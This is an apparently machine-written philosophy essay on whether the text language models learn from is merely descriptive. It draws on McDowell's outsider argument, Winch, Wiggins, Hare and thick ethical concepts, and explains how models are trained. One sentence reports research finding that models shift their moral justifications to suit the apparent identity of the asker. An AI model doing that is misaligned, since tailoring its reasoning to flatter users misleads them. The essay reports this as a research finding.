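# Does the text that language models learn from count as merely descriptive?

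## What is in dispute, and what must a reader know first?

A large language model is a computer system that learns, from a very large body of text (its corpus), to continue whatever text a user gives it. Chatbots built on such models use moral words fluently. If a user describes a man who mocks a stammering child, the chatbot will probably call him cruel and say why. It is less clear whether the model has mastered the concept of cruelty or has only learned which words tend to surround "cruel". One argument for the second answer comes from a debate in moral philosophy that is decades older than the models. Peter Winch, David Wiggins and John McDowell gave reasons to doubt that anyone could master evaluative words by tracking descriptive regularities alone, and at first sight a language model only tracks regularities.

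A word, sentence or act is evaluative if it presents something as good or bad, as deserving admiration or condemnation, or as having reasons in its favour, and descriptive otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold" and "wombat" as descriptive terms and "good", "ought" and "wrong" as evaluative ones, and adds that a neutral definition may be little more than a long list of each. Some philosophers also hold that descriptive language can state facts and evaluative language cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls this the strong distinction and contrasts it with a weak one, which leaves open whether an evaluation might also state a fact and is enough for asking what a corpus contains.

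### The inference

Applied to language models, the old doubt becomes a short argument:

1. Nobody can learn evaluative concepts from descriptive regularities.
2. A language model learns only from regularities in text.
3. Therefore a language model cannot learn evaluative concepts.

As it stands, the argument is invalid. The first line is about descriptive regularities and the second is about regularities in text, so the conclusion follows only if the two are the same. This is easy to miss because the word "regularity" is often used for tides and planetary orbits, where the patterns are descriptive. A corpus, by contrast, contains film reviews, court judgments, obituaries, sermons, complaints to the council and quarrels between strangers. Somewhere in it, one writer tells another, "That was a cruel thing to say to her, and you owe her an apology." If demands for an apology often follow the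 word "cruel", that regularity in text is also a regularity in how people blame one another.

So anyone who draws the conclusion has to defend the missing premise that regularities in text are descriptive. There is some case for it, because a model receives symbols in a certain order, and it is a descriptive fact that one symbol followed another, even where the symbols spell out a condemnation. The answer therefore depends largely on whether "descriptive" applies to a text's content (what it says), to the act its writer performs in saying it, or to its form (which symbols occur in which order).

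The same step appears in a related debate about how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) starts from David Hume's observation that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Data-driven alignment methods use records of human choices, rankings, corrections or stated preferences, and Spizzirri classes all such data as descriptive. Even when developers write out principles in ordinary moral language for the model to follow, Spizzirri counts the training signal as descriptive, since it shows only whether the model's output matched the instruction. Spizzirri gives the example of a person who ranks answer A above answer B. The ranking may come from a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity or a misreading of the options, and the record is identical in every case.

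That is a fair point about bare rankings, but a much weaker one about language. People put corrections and preferences into words, and the words are often evaluative: "A is better, because B humiliates the person who asked" gives a verdict and a reason for it. Hume's observation also concerns entailment, not learning. A child who learns the word "ought" from her parents has not derived an "ought" from an "is", and did not need to. Spizzirri concludes that data of this kind cannot settle which values a system should have. That question could remain open even if the system had mastered the word "cruel".

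### Attitudes, and words that seem to do two jobs

McDowell argued against noncognitivism, the view that evaluative judgements chiefly express attitudes such as approval, rather than beliefs about evaluative facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* divides the view into two claims. The first is that a sentence such as "Lying is wrong" has no substantial conditions under which it would be true, and the second is that the state of mind a speaker expresses with it is not a belief. Most noncognitivists today hold weaker versions of both. Noncognitivists disagree about what evaluative sentences do instead. Emotivists say that these sentences voice or arouse feelings, prescriptivists say that they work like commands, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard says that they express acceptance of norms.

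A theatregoer who dislikes a play can say "I dislike this play", which reports her attitude and is true or false, or she can boo, which expresses the attitude without reporting it. Noncognitivists think moral language is closer to booing. If they are right, a training corpus contains an enormous number of sentences that work like boos and cheers, so noncognitivists have less reason than most to regard its writers as describing things.

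Some evaluative words fit the comparison with booing better than others. "Good" and "wrong" are thin terms, which evaluate with little or no description, while "cruel", "tactful" and "selfish" are thick terms, which seem to evaluate and describe at once. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985. Calling an act bad tells a listener almost nothing about what happened, but calling it selfish tells the listener that the agent put himself ahead of others, and normally criticizes him for it.

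The obvious way for noncognitivists to handle thick terms is to split them into a description and the speaker's attitude. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, describes the pattern that Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare made familiar. To say that something is X, where X is a thick term, is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities A, B, C and so on, and to approve or disapprove of it because of them. Calling an act "cruel" might then mean "This act caused a creature pain, the agent knew that it would, and I disapprove of it for that." The description alone is meant to determine which acts count as cruel.

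The descriptive part of "cruel" is hard to improve. As it stands, it also covers a dentist. Changing it to "needless pain" brings back an evaluation, because whether pain was needless depends on whether anything made it worth inflicting. Requiring that the agent enjoyed the pain would exclude a bored and indifferent torturer. The Stanford entry on thick concepts cites Margaret Little for the general point that people would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their prior understanding of "cruel". *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) raises the issue for machines, observing that anyone who sets out to explicate thick concepts naturally has to assume that their evaluative and descriptive components can be separated.

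Failure to find a formula does not prove that there is none. According to Blomberg, the noncognitivist Simon Blackburn thinks that the range of things "cruel" applies to can be described, though he does not think the same of "funny" or "gross". Noncognitivists also do not have to accept the two-part analysis, which Blackburn and Gibbard both reject. And some philosophers who do split thick terms into parts let the evaluative part help determine what the term applies to. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, for example, propose that a distribution is just if it is good and has certain unspecified features, as a distribution, that make it good. Under this proposal, a person with no idea which features make distributions good could not apply the word "just".

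Philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation belongs to the meaning of a thick term or only to its customary use. It sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is "cruel and not bad in any way for it", which suggests that the evaluation is part of the meaning. Hare, on the other side, imagined someone who found an act fun precisely because it was cruel. We can answer the question about training text without settling this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports agreement that people who use thick terms normally convey an evaluation, so a corpus full of such terms contains many evaluations.

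The arguments that derive from Winch, Wiggins and McDowell can be called sensibility arguments. They share the thesis that nobody can master an evaluative concept apart from the human responses and concerns that give it its point. In McDowell's 1981 version, an outsider tries to predict how a community will use one of its words for a virtue, without even trying to make sense of the admiration that goes with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning in two premises. The first is that if a description alone fixed what "chaste" applies to, an outsider with no grasp of its evaluative point could learn to apply it correctly to new cases. The second is that such an outsider surely could not. Hare replied that he saw no difficulty, since a hard-bitten observer can predict whom others will call kind without esteeming kindness. Blomberg answers that McDowell required the observer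 only to try to understand the esteem, not to share it, and judges that the two camps are left with opposed intuitions about the second premise.

### How a language model learns from text

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the training procedure in terms that need little mathematics. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a neural network: layers of simple connected units, with a numerical weight on each connection. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next,

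P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1}).

After "To be or not to", for instance, it might give the highest probability to "be".

Training compares these probabilities with what the writer wrote. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true next token. Suppose the text runs "He starved the dog for a joke, which was", and the next token is "cruel". If the model had assigned "cruel" a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it had assigned 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Developers repeat this across corpora that often run to trillions of words from websites, books and articles.

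The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers also change during training, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar lists. A token starts with the same list wherever it occurs. Later layers then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so "cruel" gets different lists in "a cruel father" and "a cruel winter".

A language model learning from text gets better at predicting "cruel" by using whatever in the preceding text bears on when writers use the word, including the reasons they give and the indignation they express. Nobody marks "cruel" as an evaluative word for the model, or gives it a list of virtues or a definition of blame. But the lack of labels doesn't show that the text contains no evaluation.

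Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a related mistake, which is to conclude that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that training rewards it for predicting them. They object that the goal used to shape a system doesn't fully describe how the system works. The disputed inference makes a similar mistake about the data. It correctly describes the training text as sequences of tokens, but treats that description as complete.

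Prediction is also only the first stage of training. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train the model on example prompts with suitable responses, and after that on answers that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. Sometimes other models write or rank the answers. Each ranking records a judgment that one answer is better than another, so the second line of the argument is not quite accurate for a finished chatbot, regardless of what "descriptive" means.

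### Why the answer matters

If the training text were descriptive in every relevant sense, and a model still applied "cruel" to new cases as competent speakers do, that would be a serious problem for the sensibility arguments, because something very like McDowell's outsider would have done what he thought impossible. If the text is full of evaluation, the same success is no problem for them. The model would have learned from people who were praising and blaming, and the arguments don't imply that a learner with such evidence must fail.

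*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which simple classifiers could identify "moral foundations", the broad types of moral concern that psychologists distinguish, from a model's internal activity. According to the paper, this suggests that large-scale statistical learning can yield moral abstractions "without explicit moral supervision". That phrase is true of next-token training if it means that nobody labelled the examples for the model. A reader who instead credits the model with extracting morality from neutral facts is again wrongly inferring that the training data is descriptive because it is text. The paper also mentions signs of brittleness, such as models that change their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking.

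Models' failures must be interpreted with the same care. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises two 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In the first, which used standard ethical vignettes from published datasets, models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions of moral competence. The second used new scenarios that hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details and left out morally loaded language. Several models did significantly worse than people on these. They may have relied on evaluative words in the question, but the drop cannot be attributed to wording alone, because the second experiment also changed the novelty of the cases and the amount of irrelevant detail. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may not show the same gap. Even if wording alone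 explained the drop, the disputed inference would not follow, since a model can learn badly from evaluative text as it can from any other kind.

The missing premise also does not divide believers in machine morality from sceptics. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) is on the believers' side, as its title indicates. Dogkas, a sceptic, holds in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* that language models have no moral beliefs, track no ethical truths, and express a compressed statistical average of human norms. On this account, those norms come from the data, so a sceptic of this kind can deny that the model understands cruelty and still reject the premise that its training text was merely descriptive.

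## What do Winch, Wiggins and McDowell say the learner lacks?

McDowell introduced the outsider in a 1981 paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, to test an account of how people use evaluative words. According to this account, someone who can use such a word can detect a feature of the world that would be there even if nobody valued anything, and separately tends to take up an attitude, such as admiration, towards whatever has that feature. McDowell called separating the two "disentangling". If disentangling always works, every evaluative word corresponds to some value-free feature that competent speakers respond to when they apply the word.

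McDowell then considers a virtue as a fairly close-knit community conceives of it. The members have special concerns, which show in whom they admire and try to imitate. If disentangling works for their word, an observer could ignore these concerns, find the value-free feature, and so learn the word's extension, the set of things it applies to. The observer could then tell whether the members would apply the word to a new action "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration", as Blomberg quotes McDowell.

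McDowell names no particular virtue, so suppose some villagers have a word close to "generous". They apply it to a farmer who lends out his plough at harvest time and to a widow who lets her rival have the last word, but not to a merchant who pays for the whole village to feast. An observer who kept a record of gifts and their cost would get both the widow and the merchant wrong. He could add a rule about people who give to impress, but by then he would probably have begun to think about what the villagers admire and why.

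McDowell saw no difficulty in an observer predicting well without sharing the admiration, but he doubted that an observer could do so without even trying to understand it. He ends the passage by asking whether it is at all plausible that one can always single out the value-free feature. Since the question is whether this can "always" be done, a single evaluative word for which it can't is enough for his purposes. Blomberg points out that the experiment is purely hypothetical. McDowell does not claim that anyone is ever in the outsider's position, or that noncognitivists think anyone is.

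### From the outsider to noncognitivism

Blomberg turns the thought experiment into an argument with four premises. It depends on the idea of applying a concept genuinely, which means being able to apply it rightly or wrongly. McDowell contrasts this with "a kind of sounding off". Blomberg calls the set of moral concepts that people apply genuinely G. The argument also depends on the idea of a natural kind, which here means a grouping that could appear in a scientific account of the world and does not depend on anyone's values.

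1. G has at least one member, and people apply its members genuinely.
2. If noncognitivism is true, then any concept that people apply genuinely picks out a natural kind.
3. If a concept picks out a natural kind, the outsider could in principle master its extension.
4. G contains at least one concept whose extension the outsider could not master, even in principle.

Let C be a concept of the kind described in the fourth premise. The outsider could not master C, so by the third premise C does not pick out a natural kind. By the second premise, if noncognitivism were true, people would not apply C genuinely. But C belongs to G, so they do apply it genuinely. Therefore noncognitivism is false.

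Noncognitivists reject different premises of the argument. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson deny that any moral concepts belong in G. Ayer called them "pseudo-concepts", and Stevenson thought that only non-rational persuasion could resolve conflicts of interest. McDowell knew this, and aimed his argument at noncognitivists who want moral talk to be constrained by reasons. Hare, who is one of them, accepts the first three premises but denies that any moral concept would defeat the outsider. His theory of consistency more or less commits him to this, since it holds that a speaker who calls one act courageous must be ready to call every act of the same descriptive kind courageous too.

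Blackburn and Gibbard instead reject the second premise, which ties genuine application to natural kinds. In Blackburn's view, people can be consistent about courage even if courageous acts have nothing descriptive in common. It is enough that they worry when they react differently to two cases and can find no difference between them. Both philosophers can therefore accept that the outsider might fail. Gibbard finds it plausible that the outsider would fail with some moral concepts. Blackburn agrees about "funny", "gross" and "divine", but not about "cruel" or "courageous". Blomberg adds a reply that, as far as he knows, nobody had discussed. A noncognitivist could say that the outsider fails only with words like "gross", and that people who use those words really are just sounding off.

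Blomberg judges the argument weak against noncognitivism as a whole. But only the fourth premise matters for a question about learners, and a noncognitivist can accept it. A philosopher could therefore reject McDowell's case against noncognitivism and still agree that someone in the outsider's position would never learn the villagers' word.

McDowell tries to support that premise with Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, according to which the past uses of a word do not by themselves dictate the next one. Blomberg would rather leave them out. If the remarks are right, they hold for every word, so an outsider who had found the correct natural kind might still use the word differently from the villagers. The remarks would then count against the third premise as much as for the fourth. Croom disagrees in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*.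 He holds that McDowell's case relies on the remarks and that commentators have failed to appreciate it.

### What the outsider has to do without

Nothing in McDowell's passage stops the outsider from hearing evaluative talk. To learn which actions the villagers call generous, he has to hear them use the word, which they do when they praise one neighbour or complain about another. He may write down all the praise, excuses and gossip.

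A learner might be restricted in three ways. An input restriction keeps evaluative language out of the learner's evidence. A vocabulary restriction lets that language in, but allows the learner to sort cases only by non-evaluative categories. A stance restriction rules out any attempt to understand the community's point of view. A learner can be under one of these restrictions without being under another. A researcher who reads villagers' diaries and codes every act only for its cost, its duration and the number of witnesses is under a vocabulary restriction but not an input restriction. A colleague who has only silent film of the village is under an input restriction, but may be trying hard to see things as the villagers do.

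McDowell's text does not contain the input restriction, though later statements of the argument come a little closer to it. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) describes the version that most philosophers now discuss, in which the outsider observes only the non-evaluative features of cases where the concept correctly applies. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* makes the set-up more explicit. The learner has descriptions of several actions, knows that competent speakers apply the term to some of them and not to others, and has to classify further actions from their descriptions. She has much less evidence than McDowell's outsider, since she is given no reasons, indignation or arguments over hard cases. But even she learns partly from evaluations, because she is given the speakers' verdicts, and a competent speaker's verdict that an act is "cruel" is itself evaluative.

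The vocabulary restriction has better support. It follows from the view McDowell is testing, though he does not state it as a rule for the outsider. If speakers respond to a value-free feature, an observer should be able to grasp it without understanding the speakers' special perspective. Croom quotes Jonathan Dancy, who similarly says that someone from another culture who missed the point of a thick term could not predict its local use "on the basis of descriptive similarities alone". Dancy's claim is about what the predictions are based on, so his visitor may have heard any amount of local praise and blame.

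McDowell states the stance restriction explicitly, but writers on the subject do not always state it equally strongly. Roberts describes an outsider who merely does not share the community's evaluative point of view. This outsider lacks less than McDowell's does, so the claim that such an outsider must fail is stronger. Croom first says that a competent speaker must understand why people evaluate certain actions as they do. About a page later, he says that she must come to share their perspective, and that she needs a moral upbringing and "moral eyes". Who could qualify depends greatly on whether a learner must understand a form of admiration or actually feel it, and McDowell asked only for an attempt to understand.

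### Why descriptive categories might fail

If all generous acts shared some descriptive feature, the outsider could find it despite his indifference, given enough cases and patience. McDowell therefore needs a reason to think that there may be no such feature, and he offers the idea that Blackburn labelled shapelessness. A term's shape is whatever unites the things it applies to. According to the shapelessness thesis, evaluative terms have an evaluative shape but no non-evaluative one. On this view, cruel acts are all alike in being cruel, but they do not resemble one another in any way that a person could grasp without evaluative concepts.

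This can look inconsistent with something that most moral philosophers accept, namely that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. Philosophers call this supervenience. Let D(x) be a complete non-evaluative description of an act x, including its surroundings. Then supervenience implies that

if D(x) = D(y), then x is cruel if and only if y is cruel.

Because cruelty supervenes on the descriptive facts, a complete description of an act settles whether it is cruel. McDowell argues that cruel acts may still have no descriptive pattern in common, since supervenience guarantees only that any cruel act differs descriptively from any act that is not cruel.

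Someone could still join the complete descriptions of all possible cruel acts with "or". The resulting list would apply to all and only cruel acts and contain no evaluative word. Roberts accepts that defenders of the thesis must refuse to count such a list as the property that the acts share, and that they could support this refusal with a theory of properties. McDowell also considers the suggestion that the language merely happens to lack a word for the common feature. He says that one could coin a word, but that people might be able to learn it only by relying on their mastery of the evaluative term.

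Most of the support for shapelessness comes from examples. Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's, in which kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing the pain of a spinal tap is not. Roberts's example is tact. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Tactful behaviour is usually polite, yet a rude interruption is tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. Such cases make it hard to believe in a simple descriptive formula, but they do much less to rule out a complicated one.

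McDowell gives no positive argument for shapelessness. As Roberts and Väyrynen both observe, he claims only to remove a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that, for all we know, the thesis is true, and he replies that it may also be false. The vocabulary restriction therefore prevents the outsider from succeeding only if shapelessness is true, which nobody has established.

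Roberts also points out that McDowell never distinguishes thick terms from thin ones. Philosophers usually cite his passage as an argument about thick terms, and about whether their meaning can be analysed into a description plus a thin evaluation such as "good". But one of McDowell's targets, J. L. Mackie, was writing about thin terms, and did not think the matching descriptive classification was part of their meaning. According to Roberts, McDowell's point is that evaluative classifications in general may have no descriptive counterpart, whether or not that counterpart would be part of a word's meaning. If so, his doubt applies to a learner of "good" and "wrong" as well as a learner of "cruel".

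The distinction between what a word means and what it applies to also affects how much the thesis implies about learning. Väyrynen separates a weaker version, which denies that the meaning of an evaluative term includes a descriptive pattern, from a stronger one, which denies that any such pattern exists, even one that competent speakers have never noticed. If, to take a crude example, we discovered that all and only pleasant things are good, and this was not part of what "good" means, the weaker version could still be true, but an observer who tracked pleasure would correctly predict which things are good. Only the stronger version implies that someone restricted to descriptive categories has no pattern to find.

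Roberts describes an intermediate possibility in discussing how Elstein and Hurka split thick terms into parts. On their account, a definite set of descriptive properties may make an act tactful, even though the meaning of "tactful" does not specify them. It would then be very unlikely, but not impossible, for an outsider to pick out the right properties without engaging with the community's evaluations. Because the task would be difficult rather than impossible, a great many examples might help, and a language model learns from more text than any anthropologist could read.

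Väyrynen's main objection is that shapelessness may not be peculiar to evaluative concepts. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in terms that can be understood independently. Someone who lacked the concept of pain might well be unable to tell which new cases count as painful from a list of old ones described in other words. Biologists classify bodily structures by their form, and a structure can survive changes in the genes and developmental processes that produce it, so a description of those processes may not show what its instances have in common. If no description that avoids the word "cruel" can capture what it applies to, the reason may be a general one that holds for many words. If so, Väyrynen thinks shapelessness has few of the consequences for noncognitivism that philosophers have drawn from it.

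A follower of McDowell may welcome this result. McDowell thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire through training, and that nobody can fully state the practice in terms available from outside it. Väyrynen acknowledges this reply, but answers that finding shapelessness in more places does not give it consequences for noncognitivism. If he is right that shapelessness is widespread, an observer who tries to learn "generous" from neutral descriptions faces the same kind of difficulty as one who tries to learn "painful" that way. The argument from shapelessness would then not show that evaluative words pose a special problem for anyone who learns from examples.

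### Hare's observer and Williams's reply

Hare's hard-bitten observer can recognize the qualities that others call "kind" but does not esteem them. Suppose he meets someone whose qualities are very similar to the familiar ones but not identical. People who esteem the familiar qualities will probably esteem this person too, and call him kind. To predict this, the observer only needs to be confident about what other people will esteem. Hare is surprised that anyone relies on so weak an argument.

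Blomberg replies that Hare has misunderstood McDowell's thought experiment. Hare overlooks that McDowell never asked the observer to share the esteem. He also assumes that "kind" already has a descriptive sense from which the observer can extrapolate, although McDowell uses the thought experiment to question whether such a sense exists. Finally, Hare assumes that the qualities people esteem are purely descriptive.

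Hare's example also raises a question about similarity. A woman who brings soup to a sick neighbour is kind, and so perhaps is a doctor who tells a patient plainly that he is dying. Their actions look very different on a descriptive list, where the doctor has more in common with a colleague who says the same words to get the patient off his hands. To predict which doctor people will call kind, the hard-bitten observer needs to know which similarities matter to people who value kindness. He may well know that, but if he works it out by asking what they care about, he is trying to make sense of their esteem and is no longer McDowell's outsider. His success would show that one can predict without sharing an attitude, which McDowell accepts.

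Gibbard invented a word that fits Hare's view well. His imaginary tribe, the Kumi, apply "gopa" to the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, and then glory in the act. An anthropologist could learn to predict when they will use the word without any interest in the glory. Croom treats this two-step procedure as typical of noncognitivism and objects that "courageous" does not work this way. If it meant showing strength and determination in the face of conflict, then a man who resolutely slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in quiet would be courageous. In Croom's view, one needs an evaluative outlook to see that he is not.

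The example refutes that particular definition, but a better one would start by requiring danger, and the man in the hospital is not in danger. Croom anticipates such repairs and says that they bring an evaluation back in. A requirement that the act not be foolish certainly would, but it is less obvious that a requirement of danger does. Gibbard is also a doubtful representative of the view under attack, since he rejects the two-part analysis of thick terms. One can invent a word that works like "gopa" without believing that all evaluative words work that way.

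Bernard Williams allowed that an insightful observer can come to anticipate how people will use an evaluative concept without sharing their values, and elsewhere he called this the ethnographic stance. But he added that such an observer must grasp the concept's "evaluative point" in imagination. A historian with no religious beliefs might learn to tell what a medieval congregation would have found blasphemous. She would know which jokes were safe, and when an apology would be enough. She could speak of "blasphemous" songs in a tone that shows she isn't endorsing the congregation's judgement, which philosophers call an inverted-commas use.

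Blomberg complains that nobody has explained what this imaginative grasp consists in. It must be less than acceptance, since the historian is not shocked by the songs, but more than knowledge of a descriptive equivalent, since otherwise Hare would have been right. Without such an explanation, Blomberg thinks, Hare had some excuse for supposing that his opponents required observers to share the community's values. One might explain the grasp in terms of the historian's abilities, such as giving the congregation's reasons and seeing which new facts would have changed their minds. Hare could reply that these abilities amount to a good theory of the congregation's psychology, which she could in principle state in descriptive terms.

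Since both sides have only intuitions to rely on, Blomberg places the burden of proof on Hare, who must maintain that every thick term has a separable descriptive meaning, while his opponents need only one exception. That seems fair as a rule of debate, but it does not explain how to distinguish a learner who has grasped an evaluative point from one who merely predicts well.

### Winch on doing the same thing

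Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) came out more than twenty years before McDowell's paper and is about human action in general. Winch attacks John Stuart Mill's view that understanding an institution means observing regularities in its participants' behavior and stating them as generalizations. Anyone looking for regularities has to judge that the same thing has happened twice, so Winch asks whose standards decide what counts as the same.

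In a natural science such as chemistry, researchers can settle among themselves what counts as the same reaction, because chemicals do not follow rules. Sociologists have rules for their inquiries too, but the people they study also follow rules, and Winch holds that the participants' rules determine whether two of them have done the same thing. For example, a raised hand is a vote in a committee and a bid at an auction. An observer who classed both as arm movements would have found a regularity in how people move their arms, but might have learned nothing about committees or auctions.

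Winch's example comes from the Gospel of Luke, where a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men and a tax collector asks God for mercy. Whether the two are doing the same kind of thing depends on what prayer is, which Winch says is a religious question. He thinks an observer may add categories to those of the participants, provided that he understands theirs first. For example, Winch accepts the economists' term "liquidity preference", which business people may never use, because it can be explained through ideas that do belong to business, such as money and profit.

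Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, give the example of war, which is unintelligible to anyone who looks only at the physical fighting and ignores the ideas involved. They also describe Winch's 1964 essay on what anthropologists then called primitive societies, which takes a similar approach to witchcraft. An observer has to start from how the people concerned understand themselves, and should not treat their beliefs as a poor substitute for science.

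Winch wrote that someone could know how probable the various words of Chinese are without understanding Chinese, or even realizing that it is a language. His remark, made decades before language models, concerns word frequencies and does not restrict the text available to this person, who may have every sermon and insult in the language in front of him. According to Winch, he lacks a grasp of what people are doing when they say such things. This is close to the stance restriction, except that Winch is talking about understanding and McDowell about prediction. Winch's remark does not imply that the person would guess the next word badly.

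How much of this to accept is open to question. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000), Philip Pettit finds one set of Winch's claims persuasive and important. Another set concerns how to understand the regularities and institutions of whole societies, and he thinks only some of these claims are sound and none is well established. The point about sameness is fairly modest by comparison, since it can be true even if there are also useful generalizations about a society that none of its members would recognize.

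### Wiggins on properties and responses

David Wiggins proposes an account of what unites the instances of an evaluative term, if no description does. In *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), he pairs properties with responses, such as the funny with amusement or the shocking with a certain kind of shock. He claims that one cannot fully specify either member of a pair without mentioning the other.

Funny things are better explained as those that make amusement appropriate than as those that amuse people, because people also laugh when they are nervous or being tickled, and they sometimes laugh at a joke that they later admit was not funny. Amusement, in turn, has to be explained as the response of someone who finds a thing funny, since tickling also produces the noise and the heaving chest. This explanation is circular, and Wiggins accepts that, because he is trying to clarify a concept people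 already have rather than define it in simpler terms.

People can still get into the circle from outside. Children laugh at some things before they have the word "funny", and adults laugh with them or tell them that a remark was only unkind. Over time the children find more to laugh at in some things and less in others, and they can argue about particular cases. Their amusement changes their idea of what is funny, which in turn corrects their amusement. Croom uses the philosopher Mark Johnston's term "response-dependent" for concepts tied in this way to concepts of our responses, including colour concepts.

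Wiggins's account, if it is right, would explain why evaluative terms might be shapeless. Funny things would be united by the response they deserve, and nobody could describe that response without referring to the funny. Väyrynen agrees that shapelessness would seem to follow from such an account, but he adds that the account is more controversial than shapelessness and so makes a poor argument for it. Roberts quotes a more direct appeal from Wiggins's later book on ethics, where Wiggins asks who could seriously believe in an "ethically uncommitted" description for words like "scoundrel" and "knave" to "piggy-back upon".

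Of the three restrictions, Wiggins's account bears most directly on the one on vocabulary. An observer who records chest movements misses the response, however many jokes he records alongside them. Wiggins also makes explicit a point about evidence that McDowell's passage leaves implicit. A learner who had all the jokes but no sign of how anyone took them would still need to find out about the responses, though Wiggins leaves open whether she could do so from other people's reports. On stance, he seems to ask for more than McDowell did. The people he describes have the responses themselves and learn by correcting them, and it is a further question whether someone who merely understood amusement could keep up with them.

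The three philosophers also have different opponents. Winch argues against a model of social science, and a noncognitivist could consistently accept what he says about prayer and voting. Wiggins calls his own view a form of subjectivism and takes much of it from Hume, whom noncognitivists also claim as a predecessor. Unlike them, he holds that evaluative judgements can be plainly true, so his pairs belong to a rival theory and do not by themselves refute noncognitivism. Only McDowell explicitly argues against noncognitivism, and even his real target is wider. He names Mackie alongside Hare, but Mackie thought that moral judgements do express beliefs, all of them false. McDowell attributes to both men the idea that people project values onto a world that contains none, and he uses the example of the outsider in the village to test that idea.

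## What makes a piece of text descriptive?

Suppose a memoir contains the sentence "It was cruel of the guard to mock the frightened boy." Its content is evaluative, because it presents what the guard did as bad and specifies how. The writer's act is evaluative too, since anyone who sincerely writes this condemns the guard. The form of the sentence is a sequence of symbols, and every fact about that sequence is non-evaluative. For example, it has eleven words, "cruel" is the third, and "the" occurs twice. Someone who saw nothing wrong with the guard's behaviour, or who knew no English, could check these facts.

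Strictly speaking, a sequence of symbols doesn't describe anything. Calling a text descriptive in form can only mean that the facts about its form are non-evaluative, which is true of every text, including a death sentence or a love letter. Whether a language model learns from anything besides form is a separate question.

The sentence "Most readers called the guard cruel" reports what readers said. It has descriptive content, and a survey of readers would show whether it is true. Its writer condemns nobody, and she can add "but they were wrong" without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself if she wrote "It was cruel of the guard to mock the boy" and then added that it was not cruel. Both sentences contain the word "cruel", so a search for evaluative words would not distinguish evaluations from reports of evaluations.

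### Content without the act, and the act without the content

If the memoir's writer had asked "Was it cruel of the guard to mock the boy?", she would not have condemned the guard, but a reader would still need the idea of cruelty to understand her question. The philosopher John Searle used similar sentences against Hare, and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) recounts the exchange in *Logic Fact and representation*. Hare held that someone who correctly and sincerely says "That is a good movie" must intend to commend the film or guide a choice. Searle pointed out that "If this is good, then we ought to buy it" does not mean "If I commend this, then we ought to buy it." The word "good" seems to mean the same thing in an "if" clause as in a plain statement, although the speaker commends something only in the plain statement.

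Hare answered that in such sentences commending is "in the offing". On his view, a person understands the question "Is that a good movie?" by combining her understanding of the plain statement with her understanding of questions. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this plausible but thinks that both men still needed to explain how the combining works. In any case, a corpus contains many questions, suppositions and denials in which the writer uses an evaluative word without praising or blaming anything.

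A sentence can also express a judgment without containing a clearly evaluative word. A writer who puts "The guard laughed at the boy until he wet himself" in a memoir without comment probably means to condemn the guard. In Searle's own example, a speaker who says "You are standing on my foot" states a fact and usually also asks someone to move.

Hare would have denied that the evaluation in the memoir's sentence belongs to its content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the evaluation in a thick term is detachable, meaning that another expression could convey the same proposition without it. He compared thick terms to a slur for Germans, which a speaker without the contempt can replace with "German". He conceded that English rarely has a neutral equivalent for a thick term, but thought one was always possible. If so, the proposition about the guard is descriptive,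 and the evaluation comes from the writer's choice and use of the word "cruel". The evaluation would then belong to the writer's act rather than to the content, but the memoir would contain just as much of it.

### Two kinds of descriptive regularity

The phrase "descriptive regularities" can mean patterns among things that someone has described in non-evaluative words. For example, prisoners might eat less on the day after a guard has laughed at them. The phrase can also mean non-evaluative facts about how people use evaluative words. For example, writers who recount such an incident might often use the word "cruel", and one can report this without calling anybody cruel.

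A corpus might contain a hundred sentences built like the one in the memoir. Sixty begin "It was cruel of" and mention mocking, starving or abandoning someone. The other forty begin "It was kind of" and mention feeding or comforting someone. Every sentence praises or blames, so the corpus is not descriptive in the first sense, which requires non-evaluative words. But its regularities are descriptive in the second sense, because it is a fact that a verb of mocking, starving or abandoning follows "cruel" in all sixty sentences and follows "kind" in none of the forty. Someone with no opinions about cruelty could establish this by counting.

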